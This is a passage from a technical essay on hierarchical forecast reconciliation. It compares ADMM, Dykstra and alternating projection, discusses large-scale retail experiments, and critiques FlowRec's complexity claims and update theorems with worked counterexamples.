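The alternating direction method of multipliers (**ADMM**) keeps one vector $y$ that adds up, another vector $z$ that stays within the bounds, and a running total $u$ of the differences between them.

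1. Choose the coherent $y$ that best balances closeness to the base forecast and closeness to $z - u$.
2. Clip $y + u$ to the bounds to get the new $z$.
3. Add $y - z$ to $u$, and repeat.

Here $u$ also approaches 5 for store A. The table shows the coherent vector after each round when ADMM weights the two kinds of closeness equally.

| Round | Alternating projection | Dykstra | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|
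| 1 | (103.33, 56.67, 46.67) | (103.33, 56.67, 46.67) | (106.67, 63.33, 43.33) |
| 2 | No change | (104.44, 58.89, 45.56) | (105.56, 61.11, 44.44) |
| 3 | No change | (104.81, 59.63, 45.19) | (105.19, 60.37, 44.81) |
| Limit | (103.33, 56.67, 46.67) | (105, 60, 45) | (105, 60, 45) |

If ADMM stops early and returns $y$, the forecast adds up but can still break a bound, as in all three rounds here.

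### Four billion forecasts

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on a large retailer's demand forecasts, which extend 18 months ahead. The forecasts are weekly for single products, daily for product groups, monthly for product families, and both daily and monthly for "sort types", such as items that a machine can sort. They ran the full problem, which had 4.19 billion forecasts and 47,213 constraints, on a rented computer with 8 terabytes of memory.

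| Method | Time | Size of the negative part |
|---|---|---|
| Closed formula, no bounds | 17.2 minutes | 5,438,210 |
| Alternating projection | 388.1 minutes | 9,650 |
| Dykstra | 489.3 minutes | 9,650 |

The last column gives the Euclidean norm of the negative forecasts. Wang and colleagues allowed the iterative methods to stop once this fell below 10,000, compared with about 10 billion for the norm of all the forecasts. The published answers therefore still contain some negative values, and a user who needs exact zeros has to remove them.

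The closed formula is fast because the matrix it has to invert would take up only about 18 gigabytes, even if stored in full. The iterative methods prepare this matrix once and reuse it in every iteration.

The two iterative methods ended with the same negative part, probably because few clipped series were later released from zero. All the base forecasts are positive or zero, so the first clipping changes nothing. After that, both methods produce identical numbers as long as every series that was clipped once has to be clipped again in every later round. Dykstra's extra memory matters only if some series should be released from zero.

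Wang and colleagues' version of Dykstra's algorithm also stores a correction for the coherent step. The correction has no effect there because it is orthogonal to the coherent vectors in the weighted distance, so dropping it would save about 33 gigabytes without changing the result.

The first step of the two-pass method could save far more. Each weekly product forecast appears in only one constraint, which links it to the daily forecasts for its product group. Without bounds, we can replace all the products in a constraint with a single series whose forecast and variance are the sums of theirs. That leaves at most 47,213 combined series in place of billions. A final downward pass divides each group's adjustment among its products. If forecasts must be non-negative, each combined series has a loss made of several pieces, as in the bounded tree.

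A smaller comparison used 106,408 daily and monthly forecasts with 3,384 constraints:

| Method | Time | Relative distance from base forecast | Size of the negative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed formula, no bounds | 0.01 s | 0.078 | 1,000,000 |
| Alternating projection | 4.65 s | 0.078 | 0.00003 |
| Dykstra | 5.30 s | 0.078 | 0.00003 |
| ADMM | 11.60 s | 0.027 | 121 |
| CVXOPT (interior point) | 217.93 s | 0.078 | 0 |

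Wang and colleagues describe ADMM's forecast as much closer, which is true only of the unweighted distance shown in the distance column. The problem is to minimise a weighted distance. The closed formula gives the smallest weighted distance of any coherent vector, so ADMM's answer, which is coherent but different, must have a larger one. It also breaks the non-negativity constraint by more than the other iterative methods do. More rounds would presumably have brought it to the same answer as the others.

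CVXOPT was slow, and Wang and colleagues report that interior-point solvers such as CVXOPT, Clarabel and ECOS fail to converge on their forecasts because the values differ by orders of magnitude. This finding applies to badly scaled data, so an interior-point solver is still a reasonable first choice for a few thousand series of similar size.

These shortcuts don't help much with MinT's full covariance matrix, which for four billion series would have about $10^{19}$ entries. Petropoulos, Hollyman and Spiliotis (2025), in *Scalable forecast reconciliation through (un)guided sub-hierarchies*, split a large hierarchy into smaller ones, at random or by clustering, and apply any reconciliation method within each. Across the whole hierarchy, they report accuracy gains over existing methods of up to 4% on retail data and 7.5% on tourism data. The result isn't the solution to the original problem,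 but smaller covariance matrices are also easier to estimate, which may explain some of the gain.

### FlowRec's running times

Sharma and colleagues state that on sparse networks FlowRec takes about $n^2\log n$ steps and MinT about $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. This difference reflects the algorithms used more than the methods themselves, because the $n^3$ comes from multiplying and inverting matrices as if all their entries were nonzero. With squared loss and no bounds, FlowRec solves the same problem as MinT with equal weights. The two-pass method solves that problem in linear time on a tree, and an electrical-flow solver does so in near-linear time on a network. MinT with a full covariance matrix takes more computation, but FlowRec doesn't solve that problem.

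The proof of the $n^2\log n$ bound is also incomplete. It replaces each squared loss with a piecewise linear one and sends flow along successive shortest paths, assuming that about $m$ rounds are enough. In the two-store example, with one piece per unit, each round removes one unit of the discrepancy, so the method takes 20 rounds. If the forecasts are a thousand times larger and we still want an answer to the nearest unit, it takes 20,000 rounds on the same three arcs. Capacity scaling would need only about 15 step sizes, with a few rounds each. On a sparse network this gives a bound of $n^2\log n\log U$, provided that every series is an arc of the network, which may not hold when paths have separate forecasts.

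Sharma and colleagues argue that their running time is optimal for sparse networks because any algorithm needs at least on the order of $m\log n$ comparisons, even for squared loss. To prove this lower bound, they try to show that reconciliation can sort numbers. They take numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and build a network with one source, one sink and $n$ separate paths between them. Path $i$ and its middle node have the forecast $x_i$, and the source and the sink each have the forecast $\sum_i x_i$.

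These forecasts already add up, so the closest coherent forecast is the base forecast itself, and an algorithm can return it without sorting anything. Flows of 3 on the first path and 1 on the second conserve flow, which contradicts the claim in the proof that flow conservation forces the path flows into increasing order. The lower bound is also false, because without bounds on the flows the least squares answer is a fixed linear function of the base forecasts, and computing it takes additions and multiplications but no comparisons between forecasts. Even a correct lower bound of $m\log n$ wouldn't make the algorithm optimal, because on a sparse network it would be a factor of $n$ below $n^2\log n$.

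FlowRec ran 3 to 40 times faster than MinT in the experiments. These speed-ups don't test the theory, because the experiments used Clarabel, a general interior-point solver, rather than a flow algorithm. The simulated networks were also too small to show how running time grows with network size.

With ARIMA base forecasts and absolute error, the average time was 0.058 seconds for FlowRec, 0.165 for MinT and 0.085 for bottom-up. Bottom-up only adds numbers together, so it should be faster than any optimisation, but it took longer than FlowRec. This suggests that the timings mostly measure overhead in the software library that ran MinT and bottom-up. On the smaller tourism data set, FlowRec was 18 times faster than MinT and used a seventh of the memory. These results are useful for choosing between the two programs, but they don't show that the network formulation itself is faster.

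### When one forecast changes

Forecasts often change one at a time, for example when a store manager revises a number. Sharma and colleagues state a theorem that if one base forecast moves closer to its reconciled value, the old reconciled forecast remains optimal for every power loss with $p \ge 1$ and need not be recomputed.

Under squared loss this is false. In the two-store example, the reconciled total is 106.67. If head office raises its forecast from 100 to 103, it moves closer to that value, but the discrepancy shrinks from 20 to 17 and the new answer is

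$$(108.67,\ 64.33,\ 44.33).$$

Under absolute loss, the theorem needs one more condition. For the original base forecast, $(110, 65, 45)$ is one of the tied answers, with a total change of 20. If head office's forecast rises to 103, this answer is still optimal, with a total change of $7 + 5 + 5 = 17$. If the forecast rises to 115 instead, the answer is no longer optimal, even though the forecast is now 5 units from the reconciled value of 110 rather than the original 10. The total change is 15, whereas $(120, 70, 50)$ removes the discrepancy of 5 with a total change of 5.

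The missing condition is that the new forecast must not cross the reconciled value. To prove the corrected theorem, suppose a base forecast moves by $\delta$ towards its reconciled value without crossing it. The absolute loss of the old answer falls by exactly $\delta$ times that series' weight. By the triangle inequality, the loss of any other feasible forecast falls by at most the same amount, so the old answer is still optimal. The proof holds with any bounds and for crossed groupings. The old answer also stays optimal after a chain of such updates, as long as each one satisfies the condition.

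(The published proof assumes that the old answer is no longer optimal and tries to derive a contradiction, but the two inequalities it ends with can both be true.)

Updating the answer is easy under squared loss, so no theorem of this kind is needed. Without bounds, the answer is $\tilde y = M\hat y$, and $M$ doesn't depend on the forecasts unless the weights do. If the weights are fixed, changing one base forecast adds a multiple of one column of $M$ to the answer. In the two-store example, the total's column is $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, so raising that forecast by 3 adds $(2, 1, 1)$. On a tree, a change affects the upward pass only at the series itself and those above it. We can then find the new value of any one series by following the path down to it from the top. So Sharma and colleagues are wrong that MinT has to redo its $n^3$ calculation whenever a forecast changes.

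With bounds, an update can change which limits are binding, so the solver has to run again. ADMM can start from its previous $z$ and $u$, which usually reduces the number of iterations if the change is small.

Their theorem on adding an arc wrongly treats the new arc's forecast as certain, although reconciliation treats it as uncertain like the others. The theorem spreads the change equally over all the paths that use the arc, so that the arc's reconciled value exactly equals its base forecast. Suppose a supplier, a store and the path between them all have forecasts of 10, and the new arc on that path has a forecast of 16. The theorem moves everything to 16, which changes three forecasts by 6 each. Setting all four to 10 would change only the arc's forecast, by 6. Under squared loss, the best common value is 11.5.

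For a lost arc, the theorem limits the total squared change to the square of the flow the arc carried. If the arc carried a single path with 10 units, the limit is 100. Setting that path's flow to zero already gives a squared change of 100, so rerouting any of the flow exceeds the limit.

A last theorem covers a faster, relaxed version of the problem, in which each arc's value can differ from the sum of its paths by up to $\varepsilon$. It bounds the distance between the relaxed and exact answers by $\sqrt{\varepsilon|E|}\,\|\tilde y\|_2$, where $|E|$ is the number of arcs. Whether the bound holds depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a path has a forecast of 10 and its only arc has a forecast of 12. The exact answer is 11 for both, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the relaxed answer is 10.5 and 11.5, which is 0.71 away. The bound is 15.6 when all quantities are measured in single units,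 so it holds, but it is equivalent to only 0.016 units when they are measured in millions, so it fails.

Kyng and colleagues have a sound algorithm for growing networks, which tracks whether a flow below a given cost exists as arcs are added one by one. The total time for all the additions is almost linear. The algorithm covers linear costs, and therefore absolute loss, but its running time has the same enormous factor. For a hierarchy with a few thousand series, solving the whole problem again is simpler.
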